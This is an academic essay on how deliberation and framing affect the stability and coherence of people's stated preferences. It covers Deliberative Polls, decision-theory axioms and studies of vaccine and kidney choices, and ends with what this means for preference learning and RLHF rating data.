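If participants only absorbed a frame that favoured one side, they should come away knowing mostly that side's arguments. Evidence from Northern Ireland suggests they learn both sides'. *How Can You Think That?* (2013) reports on a Deliberative Poll about the future of schools in Omagh, a mixed Catholic and Protestant district. The organisers interviewed 568 parents, and 124 of them spent a day in small-group discussions and putting questions to panels. The researchers also interviewed a control group of 150, and questioned 93 of the participants again a month later.

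After the event, the researchers asked people to list the reasons supporters and opponents might give for their views on each of four proposals. One proposal was that children from schools of different religious composition should sometimes share a classroom. The researchers concluded that people learned opposing arguments, even in a deeply divided society. But they had not asked for reasons before the event, so they could not compare each participant's list with an earlier one.

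The paper measures how one-sided a person's knowledge is by

b = (p − a) / (p + a),

where p is the number of arguments she knows for a proposal and a the number she knows against it. A score of 1 means that she knows only arguments in favour, and 0 means that she knows equally many on each side. Someone who arrives with four arguments for a proposal and one against scores 0.60. If she learns two more on each side, she scores 0.33, although she still knows more arguments for it than against. Learning an argument doesn't require accepting it, and she may go on supporting the proposal as firmly as before.

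This suggests that the event was balanced, but it doesn't rule out frame adoption. A person can learn as many arguments for a proposal as against it, all on the same dimension. The number of schoolchildren in Omagh was falling, so a participant might learn three reasons why sharing classrooms would save money and three why it wouldn't. She would score a perfect 0 without having considered whether it would improve relations between Catholics and Protestants. To detect this, researchers would have to record how many different concerns people's reasons covered, as well as which side those reasons favoured.

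Hearing two frames may not free people from either if one is much more persuasive. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* tested how adults and college students responded to competing frames about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The effects depended more on the qualities of the frames than on how often people encountered them. A booklet could therefore give two frames equal space and still lead most readers to adopt the stronger one. That would be a fault only if the frame persuaded them for a bad reason, such as vivid examples or a familiar slogan.

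People may also be able to compare frames without an organised event. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy*, draws on research on "elaboration", or effortful thought about a message. It argues that citizens can get much of the benefit of deliberation in ordinary politics, where politicians and other elites supply most of the frames. This is consistent with Druckman's finding that a second wording often removed the effect of the first without any discussion.

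### Randomising the briefing

To tell whether deliberation helps people compare frames or leads them to adopt one, researchers would have to give different groups briefings that are equally balanced but organized around different dimensions of the issue. Everyone in an ordinary Deliberative Poll gets the same briefing, so researchers can't tell what effect a different one would have had.

Some research partly addresses this question. Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* compares framing an issue as a range of approaches with framing it as a debate between two sides. Its hypothesis is that a range of approaches leads to more civil, interesting and productive conversations. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, extend this research to how different types of framing affect deliberative decisions. A range of approaches may well make people less dependent on one frame. But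 this comparison varies how many perspectives people get, and testing whether they adopt the frame they are given requires giving different people different dimensions of the issue.

Energy policy would be a suitable subject. Take a country that generates its wind power at home, imports some of its coal and imports all of its gas. The experiment could work like this:

1. The organisers write two booklets. The first treats the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, which gives the order coal, gas, wind. The second treats it as a choice between self-sufficiency and foreign trade, which gives the order wind, coal, gas. Each has equally many arguments for both ends of its dimension, and both contain the same table of facts about every option.
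2. Chance decides which booklet each small group gets. The moderators and experts follow the same dimension as the booklet. Other groups get both dimensions, and a control group only answers the surveys.
3. Everyone ranks the same three options before the event, at the end and some weeks later. They also say in their own words what the choice is about.
4. After the second survey, some people who read different booklets meet in mixed groups and then rank the options again.

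The table shows some invented results, as percentages of people whose rankings fit each line (those who don't put its middle option last).

| | Cost booklet: fit coal–gas–wind | Cost booklet: fit wind–coal–gas | Trade booklet: fit coal–gas–wind | Trade booklet: fit wind–coal–gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Afterwards, if people adopt their booklet's dimension | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
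| Afterwards, if everyone settles on cost and the environment | 85 | 65 | 85 | 65 |
| Afterwards, if people compare dimensions and don't settle on one | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

In the second row, S rises from 0.67 to 0.90 whichever booklet people read. An organiser who had used only one booklet would report a large gain in coherence. But if researchers combine two equal halves of the sample, the best line fits only 75 per cent of people, because the two booklets produced different kinds of coherence. In the third row, the best line fits 85 per cent of each half and of the whole sample. The gain is slightly smaller, but it doesn't depend on the booklet, as frame comparison predicts.

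The last row would be the hardest to interpret. Participants may have thought carefully about both cost and trade and concluded that the choice can't be reduced to either, or they may have ignored the booklets. If they thought carefully, they should mention more than one concern in their own words and give steadier answers than the control group when researchers ask again. S would not reflect this improvement at all. The Deliberative Reason Index might, but it could also rise separately under each booklet, so researchers would also have to compare policy preferences across the two versions.

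The experiment would need more people than most Deliberative Polls. If 300 people received each booklet, in groups of ten whose members answered somewhat alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), and three-quarters of rankings fitted the line, the difference between the booklets would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of 12 points, but not one of 5.

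Online events with automated moderators could make that many groups affordable, and every group would get the same style of moderation. Organisers would have to check the moderator's summaries and prompts as carefully as the booklets. A summary that mentions cost and pollution but leaves out a participant's remark about imports would push a group towards one dimension, even if it treated both sides of that dimension fairly.

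The mixed groups at the end would show whether people can give up a frame they have adopted. If the views of people who read different booklets moved closer together after they talked, as in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, organisers could reduce the influence of any single briefing by using several at the same event. If their views stayed apart, the first dimension people learned would have a lasting effect on how they saw the choice.

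## Rules of choice: whether reflection removes contradictions

A person who sees energy policy only as a matter of cost may still prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal. Her view of the issue may be too narrow, but that isn't what is wrong here. Her choices contradict each other, and a researcher can tell this without knowing what she values. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied such contradictions in choices between gambles or products, using rules like these:

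- Transitivity: someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. A person who prefers C to A instead might pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B. She would then have B again and be three pennies poorer.
- Dominance: nobody should pick an option that is worse in some way and better in none. This is easy to break with gambles. Suppose one gamble offers a 90 per cent chance of $24, a 5 per cent chance of $4 and a 5 per cent chance of $3. Another offers 85 per cent for $24, 5 per cent for $22 and 10 per cent for $3. The second looks attractive because it has two large prizes, but the first gives at least as good a chance of beating any amount you care to name.
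- Independence: if someone prefers one gamble to another, she should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Someone who prefers $15 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $20 should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of $15 to a 20 per cent chance of $20, because the second pair is just a one in four chance of getting the first. Many people switch.

### Arguing about the independence axiom

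The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence. Someone draws one of 100 tickets and wins the amount shown.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First question, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second question, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
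| Second question, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second. But the two questions differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each question those tickets pay the same whichever option you take. If those tickets make no difference to the choice, you should take the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Allais thought the usual pattern was reasonable, since only the first question offers a million for certain.

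In Paris in 1952, Allais put questions of this kind to the statistician Leonard Savage, who chose that pattern even though his own theory ruled it out. On reflection, Savage changed his choices and concluded that he had corrected an error.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would do the same. They asked 29 people to make choices like these. Those who broke the axiom then read Savage's argument for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the sample was very small.

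Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. Sixty of them broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but many people had switched. Of the 60 who first broke it, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's case. Of the 87 who first obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's, and 31 of those chose the pattern that Allais defended.

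Some participants would have changed an answer without reading either argument. If people switch on 23 per cent of repeated questions, as Jenke and King found, about 35 per cent would change exactly one of their two answers, which is enough to move them from obeying the axiom to violating it, or the reverse. The actual figures were 53 per cent for those who read Savage's case and 38 per cent for those who read Allais's. The second figure is close to 35 per cent, but random switching should have produced Allais's pattern and its opposite about equally often, and the split was 31 to 2. Both arguments therefore seem to have persuaded some people, and whether reflection led people towards the axiom or away from it depended partly on which argument they read.

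### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted people to judge their choices by rules they had already accepted, instead of by an experimenter's argument. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Participants saw each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves. As in the later stages, their payment could depend on the decision.
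2. They made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had picked the gambles to tempt people into breaking the rules.
3. Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

There were three rules besides transitivity, dominance and independence. Under "irrelevant alternatives", someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from just A and B. "Branch independence" is the part of the independence axiom that Allais's questions test. "Consistency" means making the same choice when the same question is repeated, so it is a form of stability.

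Each rule also had an absurd opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", to check whether people would endorse any rule they were shown. The table shows how many participants endorsed each rule and what they did when their choices conflicted with it.

| Rule | Endorsed it (%) | Number of conflicts | Changed choices to fit (%) | Dropped the rule (%) | Left the conflict (%) |
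|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85 | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 83 | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | 90 | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six rules | about 85 | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All six opposites | 11 | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the choices and the rule, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.

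Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Those who endorsed a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who preferred to choose for themselves, and the difference could be due to chance. But when people saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule. People endorsed dominance most often in the abstract but changed their choices to fit it least often.

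Participants may have ignored many of the conflicts because they were tired. They ignored 31 per cent at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last. That rise could be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment, where people had more conflicts to deal with, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

### Correction or compliance

Both kinds of experiment involve some "education" or "preaching", as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) puts it, so people may revise their choices to please the experimenter. To prevent this, Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral wording, told participants there were no right answers and made it as easy to drop a rule as to change a choice. Their main evidence that participants weren't just being obedient is in the last row of the table. Few participants endorsed the opposites of the rules, and those who did dropped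 them more often than they changed their choices. People who obeyed whatever rule was on the screen would have treated the opposites like the real rules.

This argument holds for the six rules taken together but is much weaker for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested again online with 500 people. Three-quarters endorsed independence and a quarter endorsed its opposite, so most could tell which rule was sensible. But when people who had endorsed independence made choices that broke it, they changed the choices to fit 31 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 24 per cent of the time. The figures for the opposite rule were 31 and 22 per cent, so whether the rule was sensible made little difference to how people resolved the conflict.

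In the online experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflection were more likely to comply with independence. The test used puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to follow the rule 36 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 17 per cent of the time, compared with 27 and 30 per cent for those who scored above average. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that quick answers may show a strong preference for the rule. They also suggest that people use a rule to settle choices they find hard, and one participant described doing this. This would be a sensible way to decide, but it would not mean that the original choice was a mistake.

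Mongin (2019) argues that researchers should study people's reflective judgements as well as their choices, and should give special attention to people whose judgements show them to be rational. A puzzle score is a crude way to find such people, but if the high scorers are at all like them, the high scorers give little support to independence.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirm that people want to follow the rules, but find evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more demanding rules even when someone points them out. This fits the low revision rates for dominance and the two independence rules, all of which require people to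 combine probabilities. It is more surprising that consistency isn't on their list, since it is the simplest rule and people revised 79 per cent of its violations. Perhaps there was too little to compare it with, as only seven conflicts involved its opposite.

The design also allowed contradictions to disappear by chance. People could revise choices that broke a rule but not choices that obeyed one, because Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't want to tire them with extra screens. If some people change an answer whenever they get the chance, violations will fall, because choices that obeyed a rule can't become new violations. In Osnabrück, where everyone chose again, the total number of violations did not fall.

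Even a sincere correction may not show what a person wants, because there is usually more than one way to remove a contradiction. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A can reverse any one of the three choices:

- If she reverses the last, her ranking is A, B, C.
- If she reverses the first, it is B, C, A.
- If she reverses the second, it is C, A, B.

Each repair gives her a different favourite, and transitivity is no reason to prefer one repair over another. But people in the experiment saw an on-screen explanation of how the rule would have determined the choice, which may have drawn them towards one repair.

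### A night to think about vaccines

In most surveys, nobody points out respondents' contradictions. Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, tested whether extra time alone makes people contradict themselves less. In the summer of 2003, they interviewed 400 people in Hue, Vietnam, where cholera and typhoid vaccines were not widely available. Each person answered six questions, each printed on a card that offered a choice of two vaccines or neither. The vaccines differed in the disease they prevented, their effectiveness (50, 70 or 99 per cent), how long they lasted (3 or 20 years) and their price ($0.33, $3.22 or $12.90).

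Half of the sample answered during the interview. The other half kept the cards overnight and spent an average of 37 minutes on them, and 47 per cent discussed the decision with their husband or wife.

The researchers repeated some vaccines across the cards to detect contradictions. A man who buys vaccine X on one card but chooses no vaccine over it on another has reversed his view of X. Someone who prefers vaccine Z to vaccine X, but prefers a more expensive version of X to Z, has in effect chosen to pay more for the same thing.

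Of the 200 people who answered at once, 22 contradicted themselves, compared with 14 of the 200 who had a night to think. Only one person's choices were intransitive. About half of each group always chose the cholera vaccine, always chose the typhoid vaccine or always chose neither, so their answers could not reveal a contradiction. Among the rest, 21.8 per cent of those who answered at once and 13.1 per cent of those who had a night to think contradicted themselves.

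This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference among the testable respondents only just reached significance on a one-sided test for improvement. The researchers also finished interviewing one group before starting the other, to stop word of the survey from spreading, and the groups differed. For example, 26 per cent of those who answered at once had been to university, compared with 11 per cent of the others. But more educated people made fewer errors, so this probably made the benefit of time look smaller.

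The extra time had a much larger effect on what people would pay. The median amount roughly halved, falling from $14.40 to $7.02 for a cholera vaccine that was 99 per cent effective for 20 years. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2012), in *Giving Stated Preference Respondents "Time to Think"*, found a similar effect across four countries, where the average fell by about 40 per cent. People with time to think were also more certain of their answers, and most of them had consulted their families.

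Having a night to think therefore changed people's preferences more than it removed contradictions. Nearly nine in ten of those who answered at once had shown no contradiction, so checking only for consistency would have revealed little wrong with their valuations, which were twice as high as those given after a night's thought. Cook and colleagues think people used the time to consider what else they could buy with the money. Some may also have felt freer to refuse once the interviewer had left.

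Cook and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for part of the fall. People who took the cards home could look through all twelve vaccines before answering, and might have chosen the best one and refused the others. They would then seem to place little value on a vaccine they might have bought if they hadn't seen a better one.

### When thinking makes ratings less steady

*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which thinking made people less consistent. Participants rated a set of objects on an unnumbered line, then rated them again 40 to 50 minutes later. In the first four experiments, the researchers told some participants to think very hard and find clear reasons for each rating, and told others to go with their first impression. The table gives the average gap between a person's two ratings of the same object. The largest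 possible gap in the first experiment was 50 points.

| What people rated | People | Gap after deliberating | Gap with first impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Jellybean flavours | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Apartments described by nine attributes | 90 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Apartments described by three attributes | The same 90 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

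A third group in the jellybean experiment had no instructions about how to decide, and its average gap was 3.4. So deliberation seems to have lowered consistency, rather than first impressions raising it. Deliberating about the simple apartments did not make people less consistent. In the fifth experiment, 93 people all deliberated about Chinese characters. The average gap was 5.6 for those who considered only symmetry and 7.3 for those who considered five features.

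Nordgren and Dijksterhuis compare deliberation to a spotlight. A person who looks for reasons concentrates on a few features that are easy to name, and may pick different ones next time. This reverses the sampling model, because a first impression may already average over many features, and thinking would then replace a broad sample with a narrow one.

The idea builds on Timothy Wilson's research on people who explain their attitudes, which Zaller and Feldman also cited. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis summarise several of his findings. In a 1984 study, people's stated attitudes matched their behaviour less well after they analysed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found that people who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion. In a 1993 study, people chose an art poster to take home, and those who had listed their reasons for liking or disliking each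 one were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later.

Analysing reasons could weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour by giving them different causes. For example, a woman who is asked why she likes a painting might mention its colours because they are easy to talk about, and adjust her rating to match. But her feelings would still decide where she stops when she walks through the gallery.

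In five experiments where people chose between pairs of products, Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009, *In Search of Homo Economicus*) also found that the more people relied on their emotions, the more consistent their preferences were.

The results on thinking too much call for caution, partly because the deliberation that Nordgren and Dijksterhuis studied was very brief. People told to think hard about the Chinese characters took 4.6 seconds over each one in the first session, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others, and the difference was at most about 2.5 seconds in any experiment that compared the two approaches. When Blumenau had people spend about a minute giving reasons for their political views, their answers became neither more nor less stable.

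The statistical evidence is also weak. The main differences in all five experiments had p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05, and the contrast between simple and complex apartments had a p-value of 0.06. If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, five experiments of this size would all find a significant difference only about one time in twenty. Either the researchers were lucky, or less favourable results went unreported. By 2009, several attempts had also failed to replicate Dijksterhuis's related claim that people make better complex decisions when they don't consciously think about them.

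The measure also has a weakness. If thinking hard leads people to give more extreme ratings, the gaps between their ratings will widen even if they rank the objects just as consistently. For example, someone who rates two paintings 20 and 10, and later 12 and 6, has larger gaps than someone who rates them 10 and 5, and later 6 and 3, though both keep the paintings in the same order.

### Why the results differ

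If we take these results at face value, the clearest difference between the experiments is whether people could see their contradictions. Nielsen and Rehbeck put the rule and the choices on the same screen. The people in Hue who took their cards home could lay them side by side. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis instead mixed in extra objects and left numbers off the scale to keep participants from remembering their earlier ratings. Those participants could be consistent only by weighing the features the same way twice. People may be good at repairing contradictions they can see but no less likely to produce new ones, just as people who had endorsed a rule went on to break it as often as anyone else.

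The chance to revise seems to matter less by itself. In Hue, the people who had answered at once then also kept their cards overnight and could change their answers, but the number with a contradiction fell only from 22 to 18. In Ohio, where people were shown each conflict on screen, they resolved 66 per cent of the conflicts with transitivity by changing their choices. The tasks were very different, but the contrast suggests that people leave most contradictions in place because they don't notice them.

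It may also help if the options are easy to describe. A vaccine's price and effectiveness fit on a card, whereas the taste of a jellybean is hard to put into words, and a person who tries may rate something other than the taste. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the complex apartments were presented entirely through short verbal descriptions. Each attribute stayed on the screen for only two seconds, so people had to keep nine of them in mind. The Hue cards listed a few attributes, and people could look at them all night.

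A Deliberative Poll deals mostly with matters that people can put into words, and gives them far more than a few seconds to think. But participants normally fill in the final questionnaire without seeing their earlier answers, and nobody tells them which of their answers conflict. On this evidence, a weekend of discussion would probably remove few contradictions unless the organisers pointed them out. Organisers who did this would have to give participants a real chance to reject the rule their answers broke, and avoid suggesting which answer to change.

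## What deliberated answers offer a preference learner

A preference learner is a statistical or AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons. Companies use them to train chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' replies, and researchers have built them to model how people would allocate donated kidneys. Most learners get each answer only once, which leaves no way to distinguish a settled preference from a random answer. If deliberation made people's answers more stable or coherent, it could improve the data before the learning starts.

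### From choices to utilities

Suppose a person chooses between options x and y. The learner gives each option a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and assumes that

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = (uₓ − uᵧ) / σ.

Here uₓ and uᵧ are the two utilities, σ is the amount of randomness in the person's answers, and g is the scaled utility gap. If g is 0, she is equally likely to pick x or y, and as g grows she picks x more reliably. This logistic formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

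The learner then looks for the utilities that make the recorded choices most likely. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes this as minimising a loss, the sum of −log P over all the choices. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training chatbots.) A choice adds 0.13 to the loss if the learner gave the option the person picked an 88 per cent chance, and 2.13 if it gave that option only 12 per cent.

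The learner can predict choices between options nobody has compared by building utilities from their features. To compare two kidney patients, it might multiply each difference between them, such as in years of life gained, by a weight and add up the results.

A learner can infer g from choices, but not σ. If deliberation halves the randomness in someone's answers, g doubles, just as it would if she cared twice as much about the difference between x and y. So a learner that pools answers from careful and hasty people will treat the careful ones as having stronger preferences.

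### Steadier answers, different preference

The table shows how often a person would pick x, and how often two of her answers to the same question would agree, for three values of g.

| Case | Scaled gap favouring x | Picks x | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| Afterwards, if her answers become less random | 2 | 88% | 79% |
| Afterwards, if a frame adds −2.5 | −2 | 12% | 79% |

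In the last row, her answers are as stable as in the row above, but the learner infers that she wants y. If the briefing only drew her attention to one aspect of the choice, the learned preference has moved away from the one she started with. But if she found out that x has a serious side effect, deliberation has changed the preference itself, and the same answers would count as an improvement. The learner can't tell which happened by asking her the same question again.

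Testing the learner's predictions wouldn't distinguish a strong frame from a real gain in clarity either. The best possible guess about her next answer is right 62 per cent of the time before deliberation and 88 per cent of the time in both later cases. A developer who judged a briefing by how predictable it made people would therefore rate the two equally.

### Which inconsistencies do the most harm

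Random reversals are the easiest fault to handle because they mostly average out. If one answer in five is a coin toss, the learner estimates a gap of 2 as 1.4 but still ranks x higher. The main drawback is that the learner needs more data. With a gap of 2, a majority of three answers identifies the preferred option 96 per cent of the time. With a gap of 0.5, it takes about 43 answers to do nearly as well.

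Dependence on wording is worse because, if every question uses the same slanted wording, more answers only make the learner more certain of the wrong utilities.

Intransitive choices don't fit the model, because it gives each option a single number. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80 per cent of the time. The best the learner can do is give all three options the same utility and predict 50 per cent for every pair. It would then treat the person as indifferent, although their answers are quite predictable. Such cycles may be rare (the Hue vaccine study found only one), but few datasets include the repeated options needed to find them.

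If someone's preferences drift after she answers, a model that fitted her well in January may serve her badly in June, and no one could foresee this from the January data.

### The same kidney questions for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how stable people's answers are in the kind of survey that researchers use to train preference learners. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and obesity. Study Two had up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session with the patients and their features in a different order.

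Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient she chose more often, so the minimum is 50 per cent. Someone who decided twenty repetitions by coin toss would score about 59 per cent on average. On three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was over 99 per cent. On three controversial ones, it was 86 to 88 per cent, and individuals ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis were perfectly stable on all six comparisons.

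Answers were least stable on close calls, where a Bradley-Terry model gave the two patients similar utilities. The model predicts this, but it creates a problem for a learner. Nearly any set of weights would predict the easy choices, so the close calls are the most informative about how a person trades one feature against another, but they are also the answers she is most likely to reverse.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On the controversial comparisons, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds over answers that matched it. In Study Two, a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2 per cent of their answers to the repeated comparisons. So they rarely saw a choice as a mistake immediately after making it.

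Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 80 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. This gap probably understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions rather than one, and extra data makes a model less erratic. Even for an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule, the session models made the same prediction for only 89 per cent of pairs.

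*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by much the same team, had 404 participants who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers then tested how well AI models predicted answers that the models had not been trained on. They grouped participants by how steady their answers were and how similar the models from their different sessions were. For participants who were unstable on both measures, models trained on their own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher than for those who were stable on both.

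Some of that gap is unavoidable. If someone picks the same patient only 62 per cent of the time, no model can predict her answers more accurately than that. But for three of the four training sessions, predictions for the least stable people also got worse as more time passed after the session. Constant random error would make predictions equally bad at every point, so these people may have been changing how they decided or getting more careless.

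Even the most stable people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been working out what mattered to them, or may have been tired and looking for a short cut. A preference learner should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learners need people's reasons as well as their choices.

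### Ratings of chatbots

Similar problems affect the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets with scales of up to 100 points. In one, they found 44 cases where a person gave the identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

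Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as nonattitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The labels depend partly on the subject matter, since they treat an inconsistent answer as a nonattitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. But the distinction is useful for deciding where deliberation could help. Nobody needs to deliberate about "Hello", so a developer should drop that question. Another person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. Deliberation could help in this case, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

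In the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. These errors may not cancel out across people. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

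I hesitate to conclude that careful people see more harm, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent however carelessly she answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

They also point out that consistency checks can't detect people who understand a question differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting, and both will pass every test of stability. If a briefing taught everyone that "helpful" means informative, their ratings would become more consistent with one another, but the learner could no longer identify the people who had wanted comfort.

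### Reflecting with an AI system first

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built reflection into the learning process. In their first study, 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game where agents pick apples from each other's orchards. It worked like this:

1. The person judged a few examples of an agent's behaviour and explained each judgement.
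2. A language model guessed which features she was using and suggested others she might consider. She said whether they mattered to her, and could go back and revise her judgements.
3. She judged and explained further examples, which the system chose because it was least certain about them.
4. A language model used the whole conversation to predict her judgements of new examples.

The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A comparison system that used people's explained examples but no reflective dialogue reached 59 per cent. In a second study, in which nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an accident, the predictions reached 65 per cent and the comparison system 53.

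These gains don't show that reflection improved anyone's preferences. People labelled the test examples only after the dialogue, so the dialogue could have changed the labels as well as the predictions. If the system suggested that picking up litter is respectful and the person agreed, she would probably label the test examples accordingly. In interviews, several participants said they had changed their definition of respect in response to the system's suggestions.

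But only 7 of the 21 people in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second went back through the first stage after seeing the suggestions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people explaining themselves better. That would be useful even if no preference changed, especially when a system has few examples to learn from. With 30 labelled examples per person, a small neural network with no dialogue reached 79 per cent in the second study, well above the reflective system. Blair and colleagues didn't repeat any questions, so they couldn't tell whether the dialogue made people's answers more stable.

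An AI partner can influence people even when it has been told not to recommend anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to give advice on other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Before advising on one of the dilemmas, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each acting as a "thinking partner" under a prompt that named no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

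Immediately after talking to a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal goals like achievement, relative to social ones like caring for others. They shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the comparison group on a six-point scale. After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A learner that recorded people's values at the end of the conversation would have stored a temporary shift as a lasting preference. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their values shifted, so asking whether they found it fair would not have revealed its influence.

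Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influenced people's answers on purpose, in tasks where people compare two stretches of behaviour, such as two drives in a game with points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Two people who place the same value on coins and the goal may still choose differently, because one prefers the drive that has earned more points so far and the other prefers the drive with better decisions. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong values. When the researchers trained people to follow the rule that the learner assumed, people's choices came to fit it closely. Rewording the question helped only for some rules and settings.

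Such training could make preference learning more accurate without changing what anyone wants. But because instructions alone can make people's choices fit the model better, a better fit is not evidence of better-formed preferences.

### What to record

A learner that stores only the final answers can't distinguish any of these possibilities. The table lists what a developer would need to record.

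| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Answers before and after deliberation | Whether the preference changed, and in which direction |
| Some questions repeated within minutes, and again weeks later | How random the answers are, and whether a change lasts |
| Some questions reworded, with the options in a different order | How much the answers depend on presentation |
| Related questions, including some on options nobody discussed | Whether people can apply their views beyond the briefing |
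| The briefing, and the full text of any conversation with an AI system | Which facts, options and dimensions people encountered |
| People's reasons | Why an answer changed |

Developers have to ask the repeated questions both before and after deliberation, because steady answers afterwards may only mean that the person's answers were already steady. A control group should answer the same questions. With a third survey, developers could also use the three-wave reliability estimate.

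Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers would learn something from repeating even a small subset of questions. If 500 people each answer four questions twice, they produce 2,000 pairs of answers, enough to estimate the group's consistency to within a few percentage points. But four questions are too few to judge an individual. Someone whose answers agree 79 per cent of the time will give the same answers to all four only 39 per cent of the time, so dropping everyone who changed even one answer would remove most of the reliable people.

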